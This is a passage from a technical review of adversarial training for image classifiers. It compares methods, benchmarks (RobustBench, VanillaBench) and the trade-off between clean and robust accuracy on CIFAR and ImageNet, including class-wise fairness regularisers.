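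The theorem is little help in estimating the size of the loss on real images. It assumes that data occur everywhere, with no gap between the classes, whereas Yang and colleagues assume the opposite. In the smooth case, the constant grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, so the limit for CIFAR-10 is about 95 times an unknown factor, while pixel values range only from 0 to 1. The version for finite data needs at least ε^(−1.5d) examples, which is more than 10^6,900 for CIFAR-10.

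### The best weight penalty as the budget grows

Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, calculated which weight penalty suits a given perturbation budget. They studied linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, trained with the adversarial loss plus a penalty proportional to Σ|wᵢ|ʳ. Setting r = 2 gives the usual weight decay, and r = 1 gives the ℓ1 penalty. Their formulas are exact in the limit where the number of examples n and dimensions d grow together.

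Without label noise, the clean error is the angle between the learned and true weights divided by 180 degrees, so an angle of 30 degrees gives an error of 16.7%. For a given angle, the boundary error grows with ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, the width of the strip around the boundary. A penalty can therefore reduce robust error by reducing the angle, which also improves clean accuracy, or by concentrating the weights on fewer features, which narrows the strip but may not improve clean accuracy.

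When there were as many examples as dimensions, the best r for robust accuracy moved smoothly from 2 towards 1 as the ℓ∞ budget grew, and at intermediate budgets a value between 1 and 2 beat both. The ℓ1 penalty helped most clearly with few examples and a large budget, where it lowered the boundary error rather than improving clean accuracy. Tuning the penalty for robustness can therefore produce a different classifier from tuning it for clean accuracy.

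The result may not carry over to deep networks, where an ℓ1 penalty on every layer doesn't directly control how sensitive the output is to each pixel value the way an ℓ1 penalty does in a linear model. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rice and colleagues, the best checkpoint was more robust with an ℓ2 penalty than with an ℓ1.

### Whether more data and larger networks would remove the cost

The explanations differ in what they predict for a fixed budget:

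| Explanation | With unlimited data | With a larger network |
|---|---|---|
| Fragile features (Tsipras and colleagues) | Cost remains | Cost remains |
| Overlapping classes (Morris and colleagues) | Cost remains but is limited by the budget | Cost remains |
| Too few examples (Raghunathan and colleagues) | Cost disappears | Cost may remain |
| Too little capacity (Nakkiran) | Cost remains | Cost disappears if the network is large enough |
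| Unsuitable target (Pang and colleagues) | Cost remains with the usual loss, disappears with SCORE | Cost remains with the usual loss |

Experiments seem to conflict on how the amount of training data affects the loss in clean accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training helped clean accuracy only when training images were scarce. Raghunathan and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 the loss was largest with few images and smaller with more. Both results could be parts of the same curve. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a proof by Min and colleagues that, for weak attacks in a simple model, the loss first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. For attacks strong enough to change the correct answer, the loss never disappears.

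Clean accuracy also depends on network size. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Rebuffi and colleagues, CutMix lowered the clean accuracy of small networks but raised that of large ones. Bartoldson and colleagues scaled up both the data and the network and reached 93.68% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, which suggests that most of the original eight-point drop was avoidable. Changing the loss function can also recover some clean accuracy, for example by limiting the needlessly large margins that Rade and Moosavi-Dezfooli found.

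A permanent drop in clean accuracy is harder to dismiss on CIFAR-100, where *VanillaBench* finds that recent robust networks are still much less accurate on clean images than ordinary ones. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many training images per class as CIFAR-10, which fits the finite-data account, but it also has more classes that resemble each other, which fits the overlap account. To separate the two, researchers could train on increasing numbers of CIFAR-100 images at several perturbation sizes, using a network large enough that adding weights no longer helps. If limited data cause the drop, it should keep shrinking towards zero at every perturbation size. If overlapping classes cause it, it should level off, and at a higher value for larger perturbations.

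## How the methods compare and what they cost in clean accuracy

A larger network or extra training images can easily outweigh the effect of a regulariser, so the fairest comparisons keep the network small and use only the original data. Wang and colleagues collected such results for a PreActResNet-18. These are seven of their CIFAR-10 rows, in percent:

| Method | Clean | AutoAttack | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean |
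|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight averaging | 83.50 | 49.89 | 66.70 | 62.46 |
| AWP | 81.11 | 50.09 | 65.60 | 61.93 |
| Distillation with averaging | 84.06 | 49.82 | 66.94 | 62.56 |
| Temporal ensembling | 82.04 | 50.12 | 66.08 | 62.23 |
| ReBAT | 82.09 | 50.72 | 66.41 | 62.70 |
| RPAT | 82.27 | 50.75 | 66.51 | 62.78 |
| RAAT with ReBAT | 82.76 | 51.65 | 67.21 | 63.61 |

The 2025 method RPAT has almost the same clean and robust accuracy as ReBAT. How the methods rank depends heavily on which score is used. Distillation with averaging comes last on AutoAttack accuracy, second on the arithmetic mean of clean and robust accuracy, and fourth on their harmonic mean. RAAT comes first on all three scores, but distillation with averaging would classify more images correctly if attackers altered fewer than about 42% of them.

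The gaps between methods are small, and the figures come from the methods' original papers, another earlier paper and new runs. The original ReBAT paper reports 81.86% clean and 51.13% robust accuracy, which would cut RAAT's lead in robustness from 0.9 points to 0.5. Some CIFAR-100 rows are harder to trust. Wang and colleagues give MMA the same two accuracies with a ResNet-18 as with a PreActResNet-18, so at least one of the labels is probably wrong. They give MAIL 60.74% clean accuracy with the ResNet-18 and 46.50% with the PreActResNet-18, although the two networks are nearly identical. Wang and colleagues also developed RAAT, so a rerun by another group would be stronger evidence for its lead.

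The ResNet-18 comparison on CIFAR-100 uses only the arithmetic mean of clean and robust accuracy, and by that measure RAAT (58.53% clean, 25.65% robust) beats all nine rivals. By the harmonic mean, ADR (36.01) and temporal ensembling (35.88) score higher than RAAT (35.67). RAAT is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it builds on plain PGD-AT, while many of the others include extra techniques such as weight averaging.

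### Methods run with the same code

Wang and colleagues also ran six methods themselves, three times each, which removes most of these doubts. Each cell gives clean and then AutoAttack accuracy for a WideResNet-28-10. RAAT++ is RAAT with MART's loss terms:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 87.49 / 50.96 | 59.95 / 27.27 | 47.79 / 20.00 |
| TRADES | 85.35 / 51.88 | 59.51 / 27.71 | 51.14 / 20.02 |
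| MART | 82.78 / 50.89 | 56.84 / 27.97 | 45.57 / 21.07 |
| Cons-AT | 86.90 / 50.83 | 60.84 / 27.74 | 50.12 / 20.64 |
| RAAT | 87.54 / 51.76 | 59.89 / 27.81 | 49.32 / 21.30 |
| RAAT++ | 82.80 / 52.10 | 58.30 / 28.52 | 47.96 / 22.12 |

The choice of method affects clean accuracy more than robustness. On each dataset, the six methods differ by at most about two points in robust accuracy and by four to six points in clean accuracy. RAAT++ is the most robust on all three datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it is only 0.3 points more robust than RAAT, and its clean accuracy is 4.7 points lower. The method with the best clean accuracy is different on each dataset.

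Network size matters more than any of these losses on CIFAR-10. Replacing the ResNet-18 with the wider network raised PGD-AT's robust accuracy by 4.2 points and its clean accuracy by 4.6.

A weak baseline can make a new method look better than it is. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* tests A3, a small module that rescales a network's internal activations. With a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, A3 raised accuracy from 49.12% to 58.66% under 20-step PGD, but only from 44.28% to 47.28% under AutoAttack. Seven other modules in the same comparison reached between 43.40% and 46.21%. The baseline's high clean accuracy (85.04%) and low robust accuracy are typical of a PGD-AT network that has already overfitted, and other groups get 46.7% to 48.8% under AutoAttack by keeping the best checkpoint. Early stopping alone might therefore match most of A3's gain.

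### The gap to ordinarily trained networks

*VanillaBench*, published in July 2026, compares all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench with ordinary ones. It uses several references, including the most accurate published network for each dataset and an ordinary network of the same architecture. For many architectures, nobody has published an ordinary result, and a related network then serves as a proxy. These are the mean losses of clean accuracy in percentage points:

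| Track | Robust networks | Loss against the best network | Loss against a matched architecture | Loss, exact matches only | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 98 | 12.0 | 7.6 | 7.9 | 41 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 20 | 7.7 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | 38 | 29.5 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 10 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 30 | 17.9 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 30 |

The matched figure for CIFAR-100 is almost certainly too high. *VanillaBench* lists the most robust CIFAR-100 network, a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13% clean accuracy, as 20.21 points below its proxy. The proxy's accuracy must therefore be 95.34%, which is exactly what *VanillaBench* gives for a WideResNet-40-8 on CIFAR-10. The largest loss on this track, 34.48 points for another WideResNet-70-16, implies the same proxy accuracy. An ordinary WideResNet-28-10 gets only 80.75% on CIFAR-100. If the proxy accuracy is wrong for all six WideResNet-70-16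 networks on the track, replacing it with 80.75% would reduce the mean loss from 17.5 points to about 15.2. Exact matches avoid this problem, but there are only ten.

A robust network and an ordinary one with the same architecture may still differ in their training data and recipes. RobustBench counts only real images as extra data, so many of its "no extra data" networks were trained on millions of generated images that the ordinary networks didn't use. This makes the drop in clean accuracy look smaller than it is. Recipes also affect the comparison. *VanillaBench* reports 96.0% on CIFAR-10 for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10, while the one on RobustBench has 94.78%. For ImageNet, many of the reference accuracies come from an older recipe, although better ones exist, and this also understates the drop.

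Comparisons with the best published network have the opposite bias. The ImageNet reference is CoCa, a much larger model trained on image and text data far beyond ImageNet, which reaches 91.0% accuracy. *VanillaBench* lists the same 91.0% as the best result without extra data, so its filter for extra data evidently fails here.

Several figure captions in *VanillaBench* contradict its tables. According to one caption, no robust CIFAR-10 network exceeds 64% clean accuracy, but the tables give a mean of 87.49%. Another caption gives a range of 4.8 to 7.8 points for the clean accuracy lost in exactly matched CIFAR-10 networks, but the range in the tables is 2.2 to 15.8. The tables agree better with RobustBench, so the captions probably describe an earlier version of the data.

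The averages also include networks published as far back as 2018, many of them long surpassed. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 networks average 93.65% clean accuracy, about six percentage points above the average for the whole track. On CIFAR-100, the ten most robust average 74.87%, compared with 66.61% for the whole track.

### Which network leads on CIFAR-10

*VanillaBench* ranks MeanSparse as the most robust CIFAR-10 network, with 93.6% clean and 75.28% robust accuracy. RobustBench ranks it second, behind the WideResNet-94-16 of Bartoldson and colleagues, which has 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The rankings differ because *VanillaBench* uses accuracy under AutoAttack, while RobustBench uses the lowest robust accuracy found with any attack.

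MeanSparse is a change to a network that has already had adversarial training. For each internal feature, it takes the mean μ and replaces any value close to that mean with the mean itself:

$$a\ \mapsto\ \begin{cases}\mu & \text{if } |a-\mu|\le T,\\ a & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a feature has a mean of 2.0 and the threshold T is 0.3, an attack that moves the feature from 2.0 to 2.2 has no effect on later layers. The idea is that small variations around the mean contribute little to clean accuracy but let an attacker add up many small changes.

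However, the operator is flat near the mean, so its gradient there is zero, and this can mislead AutoAttack. Athalye and colleagues' workaround for operations without a useful gradient removed the whole apparent gain on all three CIFAR networks that RobustBench lists with and without MeanSparse. The CIFAR-100 row comes from the separate RobustBench list for that dataset:

| Original network | Original robust accuracy | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known attack |
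|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Two results missing from the leaderboard, whose newest entries date from 2024, are higher than the 73.71% robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues, the listed leader. In 2025, the large vision transformer of Wu and colleagues reached 95.76% clean and 74.97% robust accuracy, beating the leader on both measures. This is the best-supported claim to first place, because the model is an ordinary deterministic network and was tested with the full AutoAttack.

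In June 2026, Wang reported an even higher figure after replacing the final classifier of Bartoldson and colleagues' network with one that measures distances to class centres. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Both robust accuracies come from Wang's own test, which uses substitute models because standard attacks are unreliable on this classifier. AutoAttack gives 73.71% for the original network, slightly below the test's 74.1%, so the test misses some adversarial examples that AutoAttack finds. Given what happened to MeanSparse, an independent adaptive attack should confirm the 76.4% before anyone ranks it above the transformer.

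### What data, size and regularisation contribute

The leaders combine several regularisers with large networks and generated images. Pairs of networks that differ mainly in one respect give a rough idea of what each ingredient adds. Most of the figures behind these CIFAR-10 differences come from RobustBench. The starting point for the first million generated images is Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix network:

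| Change | Held fixed | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add helper images (HAT) | PreActResNet-18, 1 million generated images | +3.3 | +0.4 |
| Use Cui and colleagues' decoupled KL loss | WideResNet-28-10, 20 million generated images | −0.3 | +0.4 |
| Add 1 million generated images | WideResNet-28-10 with CutMix and averaging | +1.2 | +3.2 |
| Use 20 million better images in place of 100 million older ones | WideResNet-28-10 | +4.9 | +3.9 |
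| PreActResNet-18 to WideResNet-28-10 | 100 million generated images | +0.2 | +4.9 |
| WideResNet-28-10 to WideResNet-70-16 | 100 million generated images | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Add MeanSparse | WideResNet-94-16 | −0.1 | −0.6 |

Data and network size account for most of the progress in robust accuracy. The gain seen with better images overstates the effect of image quality, because the training recipe also changed.

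The first two rows measure the effect of adding one regulariser to several others, so they don't show how the models would perform with no regularisers. Without extra data, weight averaging alone improved the best PGD-AT checkpoint on a PreActResNet-18 by 1.9 points in clean accuracy and 2.4 in robust accuracy. A new loss seems to add much less robustness when averaging, strong augmentation and millions of generated images are already in use, but it can still recover clean accuracy, as HAT does on the smaller network. On CIFAR-100 with 50 million generated images, the decoupled KL loss adds 1.3 points of clean accuracy and 0.4 of robust accuracy, according to RobustBench.

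MixedNUTS recovers clean accuracy without any training. It averages the output probabilities of an ordinary network and a robust one, after a nonlinear function has adjusted the robust network's logits to make its confident answers count for more. The ordinary network therefore determines the prediction when the robust one is unsure. Suppose the robust network has 60% of the weight. If an attack makes the ordinary network certain that a dog is a cat, but the robust network still gives "dog" a probability of 0.95, the average for "dog" is 0.57 and the prediction is right. If the robust network gives a clean picture of a cat 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", but the ordinary network is certain it is a cat, the average for "cat" is 0.64 and the prediction is again right.

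On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS has 95.19% clean and 69.71% robust accuracy. The closest single network, a WideResNet-70-16 that also trained on 50 million generated images, has 93.25% and 70.69%. The trade-off is much better on CIFAR-100, where MixedNUTS has 83.08% and 41.80%, compared with 75.22% and 42.66% for the single network. It gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robust accuracy. However, MixedNUTS has to run a second large network, a ResNet-152, on every image.

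Much of the clean accuracy missing from a single robust CIFAR-100 network can therefore be recovered while keeping nearly the same robustness under the best attacks so far. The loss seems to occur partly because the robust network alone fails to learn features that an ordinary network can supply.

### ImageNet and vision transformers

ImageNet results depend heavily on architecture. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) compared vision transformers with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and found that small changes to the architecture and training scheme had a large effect on robustness. The most important change was to the stem, the network's first layers. In a standard vision transformer, the stem cuts the image into separate patches and processes each in one step. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a few ordinary convolutions, which cover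 overlapping areas. This improved robustness to the ℓ∞ attacks used in training, and improved robustness even more to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, which were not used in training.

Architecture also explains part of the rise in clean accuracy over time. According to *VanillaBench*, robust ImageNet networks averaged 62.56% in 2019 and 77.35% in 2024. Ordinary networks also improved over those years, so the rise overstates any reduction in the accuracy lost to robust training. Compared with their matched references, the 30 robust networks range from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4, though the gain probably reflects an outdated reference.

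A Swin-L transformer with MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack accuracy in the *VanillaBench* data, at 62.12%, and its clean accuracy is 78.80%. On CIFAR, better attacks lowered the accuracy of MeanSparse networks by two to three points, so the 62.12% ImageNet figure may be too high by a similar amount. On 5,000 ImageNet validation images, Wang's distance-based classifier raised one network's robust accuracy by 2.3 points and lowered its clean accuracy by half a point. On a network by Singh and colleagues, however, it raised robust accuracy by only 1.5 points and lowered clean accuracy by 4.4.

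Transformers took longer to succeed on small images. The best one on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, an XCiT-L12 from 2022, has 57.58% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues attribute the earlier failures to overfitting, and their experiments support this. They trained ViT-B/2, a smaller transformer, with different shares of generated images and measured robust accuracy under 40-step PGD:

| Share of generated images | Clean | Robust (40-step PGD) |
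|---|---|---|
| None | 77.16 | 56.85 |
| 10% | 88.89 | 62.63 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 |
| 100% | 94.41 | 73.56 |

Training with generated images raised clean accuracy by 17 points and robust accuracy by almost as much. Some of this gap arises because Wu and colleagues used the last checkpoint in every run, so the network trained without generated images did not benefit from early stopping.

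The optimiser and training length also affected accuracy. ViT-B/2 reached 94.35% clean accuracy with the Lion optimiser, but only 75.06% with the optimiser normally used for WideResNets. Switching a WideResNet-28-10 to Lion barely changed its results. With Lion, replacing ViT-B/2 with the larger ViT-L/2 raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 71.31% to 72.17%. Training the larger network five times as long raised it to 74.97%, so longer training contributed more to the record than network size did.

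With this much data, a stronger TRADES penalty no longer improved robustness. As β rose from 2 to 6, ViT-B/2's clean accuracy fell from 95.21% to 93.07%, and its AutoAttack accuracy fell slightly, from 71.22% to 70.69%. In the original TRADES experiments, raising β over a similar range improved robustness. A setting tuned on a small network without extra data can therefore reduce a large network's clean accuracy without making it more robust.

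### Uneven accuracy across classes

Averages hide large differences between classes. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robust Fairness via Confusional Spectral Regularization*, measured both the average accuracy and the accuracy of the worst class. These are their CIFAR-10 results for a PreActResNet-18:

| Method | Clean, average | Clean, worst class | AutoAttack, average | AutoAttack, worst class |
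|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 82.72 | 55.80 | 47.38 | 12.90 |
| TRADES | 82.54 | 66.10 | 49.05 | 20.70 |
| CFA with TRADES | 80.36 | 66.20 | 50.10 | 26.50 |
| FAAL with PGD-AT | 82.20 | 62.90 | 49.10 | 33.70 |
| Spectral regulariser | 83.51 | 68.90 | 49.92 | 33.80 |

PGD-AT and TRADES have almost the same average clean accuracy, but their accuracy on the worst class differs by ten points. The comparison doesn't include an ordinarily trained network, so it can't show how much accuracy each class lost. Large networks trained with generated data also have uneven accuracy across classes. Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16 has 63.34% robust accuracy on average and 35.10% on its worst class.

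CFA adapts the attack to each class, and FAAL gives more weight to classes that do badly in training. Jin and colleagues object that the weakest class on training images may not be the weakest on test images, and found that reweighting can widen this mismatch. Their own method starts from the confusion matrix C, whose entry in row i and column j is the share of attacked images of class j that the network labels as class i. The diagonal is zero, so each column adds up to the robust error of one class, and the largest column sum is the worst-class error. The regulariser reduces the spectral norm ‖C‖₂, the matrix's largest singular value, because

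$$\text{worst-class error}=\|C\|_1\ \le\ \nu\,\|C\|_2 ,$$

where ν depends on the number of classes and is at most its square root.

Training can't differentiate a count of errors, so Jin and colleagues replace each count with a smooth loss L_ij on the same images. The resulting gradient is

$$\sum_{i\ne j}u_i\,v_j\,\nabla L_{ij},$$

where u and v are the singular vectors that belong to the largest singular value. If most errors are cats labelled as dogs and dogs labelled as cats, those two entries get most of the weight. The method is therefore still a form of reweighting, but it acts on pairs of classes and not on whole classes.

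The theory behind it is weaker than the results. Jin and colleagues tested one million random ten-class matrices and found that ν never had to exceed 1.16. But random matrices rarely have one class much worse than the rest, which is the case that matters here. If all errors come from one class and spread evenly over the nine others, the worst-class error is three times the spectral norm, so ν would have to be at least 3. Their bound on test error also requires the number of training images per class to be more than eight times the number of classes. CIFAR-100 would need over 800 per class and has 500, so the bound doesn't apply.

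The regulariser is most useful as a short fine-tuning step. Two epochs of fine-tuning on a WideResNet-34-10 trained with TRADES raised worst-class robust accuracy from 23.20% to 36.30% and average robust accuracy from 52.51% to 53.46%. On a network trained with both TRADES and AWP, fine-tuning raised the worst class from 25.80% to 37.00% but lowered the average from 56.18% to 54.65%. On Pang and colleagues' WideResNet-70-16, a version of the regulariser that also penalises near misses raised worst-class accuracy from 75.40% to 80.20% on clean images and from 35.10% to 39.30% under attack. It lowered average accuracy by 0.3 points on clean images and 0.6 points under attack.

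The advantage over FAAL is less certain. Each CIFAR-10 class has 1,000 test images, so a worst-class accuracy near 34% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, far larger than the 0.1-point gap between the two methods in the table. The regulariser's 1.3-point lead in average clean accuracy is clearer. On CIFAR-100, each class has only 100 test images, so the worst-class robust accuracies of 1% for PGD-AT and 3% for the regulariser represent one and three images classified correctly under attack.
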